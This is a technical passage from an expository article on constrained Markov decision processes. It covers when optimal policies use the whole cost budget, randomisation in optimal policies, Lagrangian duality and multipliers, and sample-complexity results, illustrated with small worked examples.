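Fan and colleagues sometimes describe the optimal policy as lying "on the boundary of the feasible set". In occupancy space, this is true of any linear program whose reward is not the same everywhere, because the feasible set's boundary includes parts of the polytope's own faces. It would hold even for "always fast" with a budget of 1, which leaves a third of the budget unspent. The theorem is stronger because it fixes the cost at the budget.

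*Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization* (Ma, Xia and Zhang, 2025) uses the textbook definition of a set's boundary, which is its closure minus its interior. The flow equations make the occupancy polytope flat inside the larger space of all weights, like a sheet of paper in a room. It therefore has no interior in that space, and every policy would be on the boundary. Work on occupancy measures instead uses the relative interior, the set of points from which one can move a little way in every direction the flow equations permit.

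### Ties and several constraints

The theorem requires every unconstrained maximiser to be infeasible. Suppose that "fast" earned 1.5 instead of 3. The reward would then be $x_{\text{slow}}+1.5\,x_{\text{fast}}$, which equals 1 for every policy by the flow equations. All policies would be unconstrained maximisers, with costs from 0 to 2/3. With a budget of 1/3, every feasible policy would be optimal, including "always slow", which spends none of the budget.

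If such a tie is between a feasible maximiser and an infeasible one, some weighted average of their occupancy measures has cost exactly $d$ and earns the same maximum reward. So the constraint boundary still contains an optimal policy, but other optimal policies may have cost below $d$.

Several policies may tie for the maximum reward, which matters when checking the theorem's condition. A solver for the unconstrained problem returns only one of them, and if that one is infeasible, another with the same reward and a lower cost may still be feasible. A reliable check finds the lowest-cost policy among those tied by solving a second linear program that minimises cost while holding reward at its maximum.

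With several costs, each with its own budget, the condition becomes that no unconstrained maximiser satisfies every limit, and the conclusion becomes that at least one constraint is tight at every optimum. If all the constraints had slack, one could again step towards an unconstrained maximiser. Each constraint that the maximiser violates would allow a step of some positive length, and the shortest of these steps would satisfy every constraint.

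The other constraints may remain slack. Suppose the two-state example also limited the weight on "rest" to 1/10. Since every fast step leads to a rest that counts for half as much, this limits the weight on "fast" to 1/5. The best policy then earns 1.3, and going fast uses only 1/5 of a unit from a budget that is still 1/3. The unconstrained maximiser, "always fast", violates both limits, so its violations do not show which limits will be tight at the constrained optimum. In *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026), the bound on the number of deterministic policies in an optimal mixture accordingly depends only on the constraints that bind at the optimum.

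### When the achievable frequencies are not convex

The proof requires every point on the line between two occupancy measures to be the occupancy measure of some permitted policy. If the decision maker may use only deterministic policies, the two-state example has two achievable points and none between them. The best feasible policy is then "always slow", which earns 1 and leaves the entire budget unused.

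The return lost by allowing only deterministic policies can be substantial in less artificial problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which a firm decides when to replace an engine, with a budget of 0.2 on the discounted frequency of replacement. The best feasible deterministic policy never replaces the engine and returns 3.4545. The best randomised policy replaces a high-mileage engine with probability 0.4074, uses the whole budget and returns 4.6727, about 35 per cent more. McMahan gives an algorithm that finds near-optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time, but no algorithm can remove the slack when the best deterministic policy itself leaves part of the budget unused.

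#### Policies that cannot tell states apart

A class of randomised policies can fail in the same way, even if its members vary smoothly. For example, suppose a task has two steps, and the decision maker goes left or right at each. Going left twice earns a reward of 1 at no cost, going right twice earns 2 at a cost of 1, and any other sequence earns and costs nothing. The budget on expected cost is 1/4.

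If a policy sees the state, its second move can depend on its first. It can go right with probability 1/4 at first and then repeat its move, which costs exactly 1/4 and earns $\tfrac34\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot2=\tfrac54$. Policies that cannot distinguish the two steps must go right with the same probability $q$ at each. Their reward is $(1-q)^2+2q^2$ and their cost is $q^2$, so the budget allows any $q$ up to 1/2. Over that range the reward is highest at $q=0$, where it is 1, compared with 3/4 at $q=1/2$. The best feasible policy in this class therefore spends nothing, even though the class includes $q=1$, the infeasible policy with the highest reward of all.

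This is a small case of partial observability, where a policy has access to only some features of the state. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* studies policies that depend only on the current observation. Their reward is still linear in the state-action frequencies, so the difficulty comes from the set of frequencies they can produce. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) shows that when every policy visits every state, polynomial restrictions on policies become polynomial restrictions on frequencies. Such restrictions can describe a curved set, and a straight line between two of its points may leave the set.

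A neural network that shares parameters between states also limits which policies are possible, usually in a more complicated way. Ma and colleagues note that the feasible policies in constrained reinforcement learning can form a very nonconvex set, and suggest that knowing the set's boundary could narrow the search during training. In the two-step task, a search limited to policies that spend the whole budget would miss the best feasible policy in the restricted class.

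#### Long-run averages

If we judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step, without discounting, the frequencies that stationary policies produce may not form a convex set. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) consider problems where some policy can keep moving among all the states that matter in the long run. They prove that stationary policies produce every corner and the whole relative interior of the usual polytope, but may miss some points on its faces.

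They give an example in which this matters. A process starts in state 1, and at each step it can stay where it is or move to the other state. The decision maker wants to maximise the share of steps spent staying in state 2, but must spend at least half of all steps staying in state 1. Steps spent moving count towards neither share. A stationary policy that moves with probability 0.1 from state 1 and 0.125 from state 2 meets the requirement exactly and gives a reward of about 0.389. Lowering the first probability to 0.01, and adjusting the second so that the requirement is still met exactly, raises the reward to about 0.490.

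A policy that switches between states less often loses fewer steps to moving, so its reward gets closer to 1/2. It never reaches 1/2, because a policy that stops switching stays in one state forever and either earns nothing or violates the limit. No stationary policy is therefore optimal, and the statement that every optimal policy spends the whole budget is only vacuously true.

Omidi and colleagues give a case in which an optimal stationary policy exists but the conclusion is false. The process starts in a waiting state, where it can wait or try for a goal. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.08, leads to a permanent trap with probability 0.02, and otherwise returns to the waiting state. (This version sets the original's risk parameter to 0.2.) The controller should reach the goal as often as possible, but the probability of ever entering the trap must not exceed 0.16.

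A stationary policy that tries with any positive probability keeps trying until it succeeds or falls into the trap. It ends in the trap with probability 0.2, which is more than the constraint allows. The only feasible stationary policy is therefore to wait forever, which uses none of the permitted risk and never reaches the goal. Trying at every opportunity would reach the goal with probability 0.8.

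Choosing at random before the first step solves the problem. With probability 0.8 the controller tries at every opportunity, and otherwise it always waits. The overall risk is $0.8\cdot0.2=0.16$, which equals the limit, and the controller reaches the goal with probability 0.64. Omidi and colleagues show that lowering the risk parameter can bring the gap between the best policy and the best feasible stationary policy arbitrarily close to 1. Choosing at random at the start also works in the example with two states to stay in, where a single fair coin toss decides whether the process stays in state 1 forever or moves to state 2 and stays there.

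Discounting prevents this failure. A policy that tries less often tends to fall into the trap later, and later events count for less, so its discounted risk shrinks smoothly to zero as attempts become rarer. With a long-run average, timing makes no difference, and the risk jumps from 0 to 0.2 once the policy tries at all.

This argument depends more on convexity than on having finitely many states and actions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) covers discounted problems with continuous states and actions and bounded rewards, using an earlier theorem that the set of occupancy measures is still convex and compact. The line segment from $x^*$ to $x^r$ therefore stays inside the set, as before.

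### Other kinds of reward and cost

The proof compares the reward at a point on the line with the rewards at its two ends. A linear reward gives an exact average, but an average or anything above it would do. This is the definition of a concave function:

$$R(x_\lambda) \ge (1-\lambda)\,R(x^*) + \lambda\,R(x^r) > R(x^*).$$

The theorem therefore also covers objectives with diminishing returns, or with a bonus for the entropy of the occupancy measure, which favours policies that spread their visits. In the two-state example, subtracting $3x_{\text{fast}}^2$ from the reward gives the objective $1+1.5\,x_{\text{fast}}-3x_{\text{fast}}^2$, which peaks at $x_{\text{fast}}=1/4$. With a budget of 1/3, the peak is feasible and the constraint has no effect, but with a budget of 1/5, the peak is infeasible and the best feasible policy uses the whole budget. The example also shows that the unconstrained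 maximiser of a concave objective can lie in the relative interior of the polytope.

The result can fail when the objective is not concave. For example, $(x_{\text{fast}}-1/4)^2$ is largest when the policy goes fast either very often or never. "Always fast" has the highest value, about 0.174, but is infeasible with a budget of 1/3. Among feasible policies, "always slow" is best with 0.0625, while the policy that spends the budget exactly gets only about 0.007. This happens because the objective at first decreases along the line from "always slow" to "always fast".

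The argument assumes even less about the cost than about the reward. If the cost starts strictly below $d$ and changes continuously along the line, it stays below $d$ for at least a short stretch. Any point on that stretch contradicts the optimality of $x^*$, whatever the cost does further along. Without linearity, though, the formula for the step length no longer applies.

The argument can fail if the cost jumps. Suppose that going fast required a licence, which added a cost of 1/2 to any policy that ever goes fast, however rarely. With a budget of 1/3, "always slow" would be the only feasible policy, and it would leave the whole budget unspent. Similarly, the argument fails in the trap example because the long-run risk jumps as soon as a stationary policy tries at all.

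#### Limits on the probability of overspending

Many safety requirements limit the probability of a bad outcome rather than an average cost. In the two-state example, one might require that at most 20 per cent of runs have a discounted cost above 1/3. The occupancy measure does not record the share of runs that exceed a given cost.

Adding the missing information to the state solves this problem. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) study fixed-length tasks in which a system must stay safe with at least a given probability. They add to the state the cost accumulated so far and a marker for whether the system has stayed safe. The probability of safety is the expected value of this marker at the end of a run, so the requirement becomes an ordinary limit on an expected value in a larger problem, where the boundary argument applies.

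In the two-state example, only runs that open with "fast" exceed a cost of 1/3. A policy that remembers whether it has made its first move can therefore open with "fast" in 20 per cent of runs and go fast at every later opportunity in all runs. It earns $0.2\cdot2+0.8\cdot1.5=1.6$ and uses all of the permitted probability. Without that memory, the best policy within the limit goes fast with probability 0.2 at every visit to A and earns only about 1.27. The remembering policy has an expected cost of 0.4, so although it lies on the boundary of the probability limit, it would be infeasible under the original expected-cost budget of 1/3.

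A policy that uses its whole allowance for failure can behave in ways nobody wants. Schmid and colleagues describe a delivery robot that should save energy and must reach its target safely with a probability of 0.6. Under the standard formulation, the robot sometimes deliberately abandons a delivery, because a failed run uses little energy. They also give a one-step example in which one action carries no penalty but is always unsafe, while the other carries a penalty of 1 and is safe half the time. If the required safety is 25 per cent, the only optimal policy chooses each action half the time and achieves exactly 25 per cent.

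Schmid and colleagues therefore count only the costs of safe runs. In the one-step example, it is then also optimal to always choose the action that can succeed, which gives 50 per cent safety. In their simulations of the delivery robot, the average cost of successful runs fell from 21.8 to 19.7.

### Budgets that are too loose or too tight

The remaining premise is that unconstrained maximisers are infeasible. In the two-state example, this holds for every budget below 2/3, the cost of "always fast", and above 2/3 the constraint is irrelevant. The premise is sufficient but not necessary. At a budget of exactly 2/3 it fails because "always fast" is feasible, but the conclusion still holds because that policy costs exactly $d$.

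The other extreme is a budget of zero when costs cannot be negative. Every feasible policy then has a cost of exactly 0, so all of them are on the constraint boundary and the feasible interior is empty. The theorem is still true but no longer helps to tell good policies from bad ones. The same happens whenever $d$ equals the lowest cost any policy can achieve. Results about multipliers often exclude this case by assuming that some policy has a cost below $d$.

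Strict safety requirements often have a budget of zero. An almost-sure constraint, which allows no run to exceed the cost limit, has a budget of zero when written as a limit on the probability of exceeding it. A policy that satisfies this constraint may stay well below the cost limit in every run, and the boundary theorem gives no reason to expect it to come closer.

### From all policies to a parameterised class

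The theorem covers all stationary policies, but a learning program searches only those that its parameters can represent. Fan and colleagues address this narrower search in a corollary. Suppose that the theorem's conditions hold, and that a best feasible parameter setting exists and earns as much reward as the best feasible policy of any kind. Then every globally best parameter setting produces a policy that is optimal among all stationary policies, so by the theorem that policy's cost is exactly $d$.

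The assumption that the class contains a policy this good is called realizability. One usually cannot verify it directly, because that would require knowing the best feasible reward, which is what the program is meant to find. It can also fail narrowly in very expressive classes. Softmax, the standard way to turn a network's outputs into probabilities, gives every action a positive probability. If state A had the useless "spin" action, the best policy would never spin, so softmax policies could get arbitrarily close to the reward of 1.5 but never reach it. There would then be no best parameter setting for the corollary to describe.

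The proof of the theorem still gives useful information in such cases. Suppose that a feasible policy with occupancy measure $x$ falls short of the best feasible reward by an amount $h$. Rearranging the lower bound on the loss gives

$$d-C(x) \;\le\; h\cdot\frac{C(x^r)-C(x)}{R(x^r)-R(x)}.$$

A nearly optimal policy therefore leaves little of the budget unused, unless the unconstrained maximiser gains very little reward for a lot of extra cost. In the original two-state example, the unused budget is always at most 2/3 of the shortfall in reward, so a policy within 0.03 of the best reward leaves at most 0.02 unused.

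Whether a policy class contains nearly optimal policies depends on how closely it can imitate arbitrary ones. Paternain and colleagues consider classes that can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of $\varepsilon$ in every state. They prove that the occupancy measures then differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the same bound applies to the difference in expected costs. The bound is $2\varepsilon$ with a discount factor of 0.5, but $100\varepsilon$ with 0.99, where guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would require matching the action probabilities to within 0.0001. The imitation may also slightly exceed the budget, so to be sure of a feasible result, one has to imitate a policy whose expected cost is slightly below the budget.

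The corollary also covers only global optima. If a policy visits every state and has a separate, freely adjustable probability for every action in each state, the line in the proof gives a continuous path of policies starting from it. Reward rises along that path from the start, so such a policy cannot be a local maximum if it has slack, unless it is already an unconstrained maximiser. A network with shared parameters may be unable to follow the path. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that such a parameterisation can create extra local stationary points, and they do not claim that every constrained maximiser in parameter space lies on the constraint boundary.

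## The form of the optimal policy and the price of the budget

The boundary theorem determines the expected cost of an optimal policy but not the policy's form. The linear program shows how much an optimal policy has to randomise and how much more reward a slightly larger budget would allow.

### One extra action per constraint

If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive entries than equations. When an optimal solution has more, its positive entries can be shifted along some direction without violating any equation. The reward cannot rise in that direction or the opposite one, since the solution is optimal, so it stays constant. Shifting until one entry reaches zero, and repeating this until no such direction remains, gives a basic solution, which is a corner of the feasible set.

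A CMDP with $|S|$ states and $K$ constraints has $|S|$ flow equations and $K$ cost rows, which become equations when each is given a slack variable. Some optimal solution therefore has at most $|S|+K$ positive variables, including slacks. Each state that the policy visits needs at least one of them, because the policy must take some action there. States that it never visits do not leave spare variables for other states, because their flow equations reduce to $0=0$ for the actions in use and drop out of the count. At most $K$ positive variables therefore remain for additional actions. A constraint with unused budget uses one of these for its slack, so only active constraints can make additional actions necessary.

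With one constraint, some optimal policy is therefore deterministic in every state except possibly one, where it randomises between two actions. The optimum of the two-state example has three positive weights, one more than the number of states. The engine-replacement policy also randomises in only one state. With two constraints, an optimal policy may need to randomise between two actions in each of two states, or among three actions in one state.

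Szepesvári's essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the same count and attributes it to Altman's 1999 book. For long-run averages, Ross (1989) proved in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* that some optimal policy randomises in at most $K$ states. He assumed that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. For one constraint, Beutler and Ross had shown in 1985 that the optimum is either a deterministic policy or one that chooses between two fixed deterministic policies at each step by tossing a biased coin.

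The optimum is also a mixture of a few deterministic policies. The corners of the occupancy polytope are deterministic policies, and a cost limit cuts the polytope with a plane. Each new corner lies where the plane crosses an edge between two old corners, so it is a weighted average of two deterministic policies. With $K$ limits, a new corner lies on a face of at most $K$ dimensions, and any point on such a face is a weighted average of at most $K+1$ of its corners.

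The result about mixtures also holds for continuous states under suitable conditions, though counting equations cannot prove it because there are infinitely many equations. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove it for problems that minimise a total undiscounted cost, with non-negative costs and a state where the process ends. They credit Feinberg and Rothblum with an earlier version for a class of problems that includes discounted ones.

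A mixture needs one random choice before the start, whereas a stationary policy may randomise every time it visits a state. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits the total randomisation over any run. A policy that can keep track of time sometimes needs no randomisation. In the two-state example, a policy that goes slow once and then always goes fast costs $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac13$ and earns $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot2=\tfrac32$. This policy is deterministic and optimal, and every run costs exactly the budget. Such schedules do not fit every budget. For example, no fixed sequence of slow and fast steps costs exactly 0.4, so a budget of 0.4 would still need one random choice.

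*Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* extends the bound to problems whose rewards and costs have different discount factors. If a feasible policy exists, some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic from some step onward. Before that step it may randomise, but this adds at most as many actions to those of a deterministic policy as there are constraints.

### The optimal reward as a function of the budget

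Let $v(d)$ be the highest expected reward of any policy that is feasible with budget $d$. It never falls as $d$ grows, because every policy that is feasible with a smaller budget is also feasible with a larger one.

The function $v$ is also concave. If we average the occupancy measures of optimal policies for two budgets, the resulting policy uses at most the average of the two budgets and gets the average of the two rewards. The best reward at the average budget is therefore at least that high. Paternain and colleagues also prove this for continuous states and actions, where the graph of $v$ may be a smooth curve.

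With finitely many states and actions, the graph of $v$ consists of straight pieces. If we plot each policy's cost and reward as a point, the points fill a polygon whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The graph follows the upper edge of this polygon to its highest point and is flat after that.

In the two-state example, the polygon is a single line from "always slow" to "always fast", with a slope of 1.5. A third action in state A gives it a proper area. Suppose that "careful" earns 1.6 at a cost of 0.25 and keeps the process in A. The policy "always careful" then has a reward of 1.6 and a cost of 0.25, and the slope of $v$ depends on the budget:

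| Budget | Optimal policy | Reward gained per unit of extra budget |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1/4 | mixes "slow" and "careful" | 2.4 |
| between 1/4 and 2/3 | mixes "careful" and "fast" | 0.96 |
| above 2/3 | always fast | 0 |

The original budget of 1/3 exceeds the cost of "always careful" by 1/12, so the best reward is $1.6+0.96\cdot\tfrac1{12}=1.68$. The optimal occupancy measure combines 4/5 of the measure for "always careful" with 1/5 of the measure for "always fast". This gives weights of 4/5 on "careful", 2/15 on "fast" and 1/15 on "rest". State A has total weight 14/15, so the policy goes fast there with probability $\tfrac2{15}\div\tfrac{14}{15}=\tfrac17$ and is careful otherwise. It never goes slow, because with one constraint an optimal policy needs only one more action than a deterministic policy.

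With a budget of exactly 1/4, the deterministic policy "always careful" is optimal and uses the whole budget. The graph has a kink there because raising the budget slightly would add 0.96 reward per unit of budget, while lowering it slightly would remove 2.4 per unit.

### Multipliers and the dual program

The slope of $v$ also appears as the solution of a second optimisation problem, known as the dual. Instead of imposing the budget, one can charge a price $\lambda\ge0$ for each unit of cost above the budget and pay the same price for each unused unit. With $R(x)$ and $C(x)$ for the reward and cost of an occupancy measure $x$, this gives the Lagrangian

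$$L(x,\lambda) = R(x) - \lambda\,[C(x)-d].$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising the Lagrangian over all policies is an ordinary Markov decision problem with reward $r-\lambda c$. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the maximum. A feasible policy has $C(x)\le d$, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as its reward. Every $D(\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on $v(d)$, and the dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound.

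Strong duality means that the lowest bound equals $v(d)$, and it follows from concavity. Draw a straight line that touches the graph of $v$ at $d$ and lies on or above it everywhere else, and let $\lambda$ be its slope. A policy with cost $C(x)$ cannot earn more than $v(C(x))$, so

$$R(x) \le v(C(x)) \le v(d) + \lambda\,[C(x)-d].$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $L(x,\lambda)\le v(d)$ for every policy, so $D(\lambda)\le v(d)$. But $D(\lambda)$ is also an upper bound on $v(d)$, so the two are equal. The optimal multipliers are exactly the slopes of such touching lines. The multiplier is unique where $v$ has a single slope, but at a kink many lines touch the graph. For example, with "careful" available and a budget of 1/4, every multiplier from 0.96 to 2.4 is optimal.

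Paternain and colleagues also assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy every constraint strictly. A curved graph could start out vertically at the smallest feasible budget, where no touching line would have a finite slope. This can't happen in a finite problem, because its graph is made of straight pieces. For problems with countably many states, Altman showed in 1998 that the two linear programs have the same value under suitable conditions.

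The full dual program also has a multiplier $V(s)$ for each flow equation:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & (1-\gamma)\sum_s\rho(s)V(s)+\lambda d\\
\text{subject to}\quad & V(s)\ge r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\quad\text{for every } s,a,\\
& \lambda\ge0.
\end{aligned}$$

*Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) notes that the multipliers of the flow equations correspond to the value function. Here $V(s)$ is the highest discounted total of $r-\lambda c$ a policy can collect from state $s$.

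Let $\ell(s,a)$ be the left side of the inequality for $(s,a)$ minus the right side. This is the loss from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, when each unit of cost has price $\lambda$. Multiply each $\ell(s,a)$ by $x(s,a)$, add over all pairs, and simplify with the flow equations. For optimal values of $V$ and $\lambda$, the result is

$$v(d)-R(x) = \lambda\,[d-C(x)] + \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,\ell(s,a).$$

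A feasible policy can therefore fall short of the best reward in two ways, by leaving budget unused or by taking inferior actions. Both terms on the right are non-negative, so a feasible policy is optimal only if both are zero, a condition known as complementary slackness. An optimal policy must give zero weight to any action with a positive loss, and it must use the whole budget if the multiplier is positive.

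With "careful" available and a budget of 1/3, the dual solution is $\lambda=0.96$, $V(A)=2.72$ and $V(B)=1.36$. "Careful", "fast" and "rest" have no loss, and "slow" has a loss of 0.36. The equation then gives the shortfalls of two other policies. "Always careful" leaves 1/12 of a unit of the budget unused, so it earns $0.96\cdot\tfrac1{12}=0.08$ less than the optimal 1.68. The old optimum, which goes fast with probability 2/5 and slow otherwise, uses the whole budget but has half its weight on "slow", so it earns $0.36\cdot\tfrac12=0.18$ less.

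#### The theorem's condition in terms of multipliers

The theorem of Fan and colleagues requires that no unconstrained maximiser be feasible, or equivalently, that zero not be an optimal multiplier. At $\lambda=0$ the Lagrangian is the reward, so $D(0)$ is the highest reward any policy can earn. If zero is an optimal multiplier, strong duality gives $v(d)=D(0)$, so some feasible policy earns the unconstrained maximum. Conversely, if an unconstrained maximiser is feasible, then $v(d)=D(0)$. Since $D(\lambda)\ge v(d)$ for every $\lambda\ge 0$, zero minimises $D$ and is therefore an optimal multiplier.

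Under the theorem's condition, every optimal multiplier is therefore positive, and complementary slackness implies that every optimal policy uses the whole budget. One positive optimal multiplier is enough for this conclusion, which is why it also holds at the borderline budget of 2/3 in the original two-state example. The theorem's condition fails there, but every multiplier from 0 to 1.5 is optimal.

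The converse also holds in finite problems. Strict complementarity, a standard result on linear programs, implies that if zero is the only optimal multiplier, some optimal policy has slack. All optimal policies therefore lie on the constraint boundary exactly when some optimal multiplier is positive.

### Why the right multiplier does not give the right policy

Even when strong duality holds, finding the optimal multiplier and maximising the reward minus the weighted cost can fail to identify the constrained optimum. In the two-state example with only "slow" and "fast", the reward is $1+1.5\,x_{\text{fast}}$ and the cost is $x_{\text{fast}}$. With a multiplier of 1.5, every policy has a weighted reward of 1, so "always slow" and "always fast" tie with the constrained optimum. With a slightly lower multiplier, "always fast" is the only maximiser, and with a slightly higher one, "always slow"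 is. No multiplier makes the constrained optimum, whose cost is exactly 1/3, the only maximiser.

Adding "careful" does not make the weighted reward give the right policy at this budget. With a weight of 0.961 on cost, the best policy is "always careful", which leaves a quarter of the budget unused. With a weight of 0.959, the best policy always goes fast and uses twice the budget. At a budget of 1/4, however, the weighted reward does give the right policy, because "always careful" is the unique maximiser for any weight strictly between 0.96 and 2.4.

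A single weighted reward is not always enough to solve a constrained problem, and Szepesvári calls the belief that it is the "scalarization fallacy". If it were, every constrained problem would have an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, as every ordinary problem does, but the two-state example has none. The constrained optimum maximises the Lagrangian, but whenever it has to randomise, infinitely many other policies maximise it too.

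He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each option with equal probability, Alice does equally well with any strategy. But Bob can gain by changing his strategy unless Alice also picks each option with equal probability. Similarly, the right policy remains a best response even when the multiplier can change in response to it.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three locations. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two monitored locations, and otherwise as much time as possible in a central one. From the centre it can go to either monitored location, and from there it can stay or return. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each location. If both monitored locations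 have a weight below 1, maximising the weighted reward means returning to the centre as often as possible, so the agent spends half of all steps there. If one has a weight above 1 and above the other's, the agent stays in that location forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy ties.

#### Choosing among the tied policies

With a known model and one constraint, an optimal policy is easy to recover by taking the lowest-cost and highest-cost policies that tie at the optimal multiplier and averaging their occupancy measures, weighting the average so that its cost equals the budget. For "always slow" and "always fast", this gives the half-and-half mixture from before. But the method requires the exact multiplier, since a small error breaks the tie. Grontas and colleagues note that reconstructing a policy from a dual solution is generally no easier than solving the original problem.

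Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead add the multipliers to the state. During training, the agent learns a policy that maximises the weighted reward for every possible set of multipliers. During use, a multiplier rises when the agent has recently fallen short of the corresponding requirement and falls when the agent has exceeded it. The multipliers thus record past shortfalls, and the agent switches between policies as they change. In the three-location example, the agent alternates between periods of staying at a monitored location and periods of leaving at once. Neither behaviour solves the problem alone, but over time the agent spends exactly a third of its steps at that location.

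Under their assumptions, the time averages satisfy every constraint with probability one, and the average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $\eta$ is the step size for the multipliers and $B$ bounds how far a single step's reward can be from its requirement. They also tested the method on a square area with four regions that the agent had to monitor for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

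The guarantee applies to the agent's long-run behaviour, so the policy in place when the updates stop may not be a good one. The long-run scope also makes the guarantee less useful for heavily discounted problems. In the two-state example, the first step carries half of the total weight, so later switching can do little to make up for it.

Another option is to average the policies used during training, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging the parameters of neural networks does not average the policies, so one would have to store the whole sequence of networks. Grontas and colleagues mention a third approach, which adds a curved term to the Lagrangian so that it has a single maximiser, but this slightly changes the problem being solved. Their own algorithm avoids this change by alternating between an ordinary decision problem with a quadratic term and a projection onto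 the constraint set. Its latest solution converges to an optimum, but it requires known transition probabilities.

Szepesvári's remedy is to keep a single policy and update it in small gradient steps while adjusting the multiplier much faster. He tried this on a problem with one state and two actions, where the first action had to have a probability of at least 1/2 and the objective favoured the second. The probability converged to 1/2, though slowly and with oscillations. When he reversed the speeds, the probability kept swinging between 0 and 1. He had not seen a complete proof that the method works and listed this as an open question.

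#### Whether a single reward can express every goal

Szepesvári's main interest was the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's 2004 proposal that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints on expected values. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) similarly conclude that a fixed reward for each state-action pair cannot express the goals of a broader class of problems, which includes CMDPs. Bowling, Martin and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without accepting or rejecting it outright.

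The negative result assumes that the states and actions stay the same. A single reward can do more if the state also records the cost incurred so far. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) compares two ways to use this record. A 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues enforces the limit in every run by giving a reward of minus infinity once the process violates the constraint. The 2026 paper instead assigns a potential to each recorded total and adds the change in potential to the reward at every step. These additions stay bounded, and the intermediate potentials cancel over a whole run.

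Enlarging the state is not enough if the reward does not depend on the added information. "Slow once, then always fast" is an optimal policy for an agent that can count steps, but with a multiplier of 1.5 this policy still ties with every other policy.

### Learning which corner is optimal

If the transition probabilities are unknown, an algorithm must estimate them from samples. The average of $N$ independent samples typically has an error proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Under the best worst-case guarantees for CMDPs, an algorithm therefore needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ to find a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and which exceeds each budget by at most $\varepsilon$.

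Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, use the corners of the linear program to reduce the sample complexity to roughly $1/\varepsilon$. Faster guarantees for ordinary decision problems usually rely on a gap between the best policy and the next best. Randomised policies have no such gap, because a slight change in the probabilities gives a policy that is only slightly worse. Jiang and Ye therefore compare only corners, of which there are finitely many, and measure a problem's difficulty by the distance $\Delta$ between the optimal corner and the suboptimal ones.

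The example with "careful" and a budget of 1/3 has four corners:

| Corner | Reward | Budget used |
|---|---|---|
| "Careful" and "fast" | 1.68 | 1/3 |
| "Always careful" | 1.60 | 1/4 |
| "Slow" and "fast" | 1.50 | 1/3 |
| "Always slow" | 1.00 | 0 |

The gap in reward is 0.08. If the budget fell towards 1/4, the gap would shrink towards zero because the best corner would approach "always careful". An algorithm would then need more precise estimates to tell the two apart.

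Jiang and Ye's algorithm first eliminates alternatives until it identifies an optimal basis, which specifies which weights may be positive and which constraints are active. Several bases can be optimal, though earlier work on similar linear programs often assumed that only one was. The algorithm avoids this assumption by selecting one optimal basis and keeping to it.

Given the basis, finding the policy only requires solving linear equations. In the example, the basis consists of "careful", "fast" and "rest", and the cost constraint is active. The two flow equations and the equation $0.25\,x_{\text{careful}}+x_{\text{fast}}=\tfrac13$ then determine the three weights. The algorithm solves such equations again as new samples arrive and averages the solutions. It also adjusts the right-hand sides to the remaining resources, so using too much in earlier rounds leaves less for later ones. Jiang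 and Ye prove that the accumulated error grows only in proportion to $\log N$, so the average error is proportional to $\log N/N$.

For an error of $\varepsilon=0.001$, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is a million and $1/\varepsilon$ is a thousand, but the other factors in the guarantee can outweigh this gain. Jiang and Ye compare the bounds for problems without cost constraints. The older bound is proportional to the number of states and to $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, while theirs is proportional to the fourth power of the number of states, to $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ and to $1/\Delta$. With 100 states, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\Delta=0.1$, the new bound is smaller only for errors below about one billionth, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are upper bounds, so the algorithm may need far fewer samples in practice.

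The main analysis also assumes that the algorithm can request a sample for any state and action, as with a simulator. A robot learning in the real world can sample only the state it is in. Jiang and Ye extend the method to this case and to fixed sets of recorded data, and the number of samples needed is again roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

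## Multiplier methods and why they circle the boundary

The optimal multiplier is not known in advance, so most multiplier methods adjust it while training the policy. They are called primal-dual methods because optimisation theory calls the policy the primal variable and the multiplier the dual variable. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, call the basic version perhaps the most commonly used algorithm in constrained reinforcement learning. With this version, the policy tends to move back and forth across the budget because of the same linearity that puts the optimum on the constraint boundary.

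### The two updates

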